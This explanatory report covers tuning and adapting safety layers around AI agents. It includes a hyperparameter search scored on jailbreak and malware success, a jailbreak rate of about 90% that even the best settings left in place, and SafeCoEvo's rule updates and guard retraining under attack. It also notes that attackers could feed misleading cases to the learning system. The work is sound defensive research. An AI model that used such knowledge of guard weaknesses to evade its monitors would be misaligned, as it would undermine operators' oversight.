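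Testing every setting on 150 prompts took 7,200 answers. At about eight seconds per answer, that is sixteen hours. Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a program that chooses which setting to try next based on earlier results, and had it minimize

0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × flagged harmless prompts + 0.1 × delay.

Optuna tested 24 settings on 30 prompts each and found some about as good as the best from the full search, in roughly an eighth of the time. An operator could run a search like this on the day a new model arrives. But each trial used only ten prompts of each type, so a single answer changed a success rate by ten percentage points.

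Even the best settings left the measured jailbreak success rate around 90%, compared with 98% without safeguards. Tuning can't do much for a layer whose parts are too weak. But the 90% figure may be misleading, because the same classifier both filtered the answers and scored the results. The filter should already have replaced any answer the classifier rated as probably harmful with a refusal, so the classifier may have been counting refusals to harmful prompts as harmful.

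Cheng and colleagues' system, SafeCoEvo, revises the written rules around the agent after each task, including the agent's safety instructions, permissions and record of past cases. Less often, it retrains the guard that judges the agent's actions, penalizing it more for missing a dangerous action than for blocking a safe one. The agent's own model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, doesn't change.

The table gives results for 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, many of them with attacks.

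| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Guard alone | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| SafeCoEvo without updates | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| With updated rules | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| With updated rules and a retrained guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement came from updating the rules, which an operator can do without training anything. On 300 new tasks, with the system frozen, unsafe outcomes fell to 7.7% whether or not the team had retrained the guard. Retraining it on the whole series of tasks lowered them to 5.7%, or about six fewer unsafe outcomes.

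Cheng and colleagues also repeated the process with Qwen3.7-Flash as the agent's model. The share of new tasks with unsafe outcomes was about 45 percentage points lower than with the best competing method. Because the system adapted again, this is good evidence that the process works with another model, but not that rules learned with DeepSeek would protect Qwen before the system adapted to it. When they changed the guard instead of the agent's model, unsafe outcomes stayed low, at 7.3%, but the agent completed only 49% of the new tasks, compared with 80% with the original guard. A company that replaces its guard can therefore lose much of the product's usefulness even if the product stays safe.

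The main obstacle to using SafeCoEvo in a product is getting feedback on whether each outcome was safe. The benchmarks provided this feedback after every task. In real use, someone would have to find out, and some harm stays hidden for weeks. An attacker might also try to create misleading cases for the system to learn from.

Automatic adjustment can also produce rules that fit only the test. Li and colleagues' design includes a reviewer, a language model that examines each proposed harness without access to the test tasks and rejects rules that a simple renaming would defeat. Without the reviewer, the harnesses did as well or better on the tasks used to develop them, but their score on new tasks (the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeeded) was 19.5 points lower on average. An operator who retunes a layer for each new model therefore needs tests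 that the tuning program never uses, and must replace them once their results start to influence the tuning.
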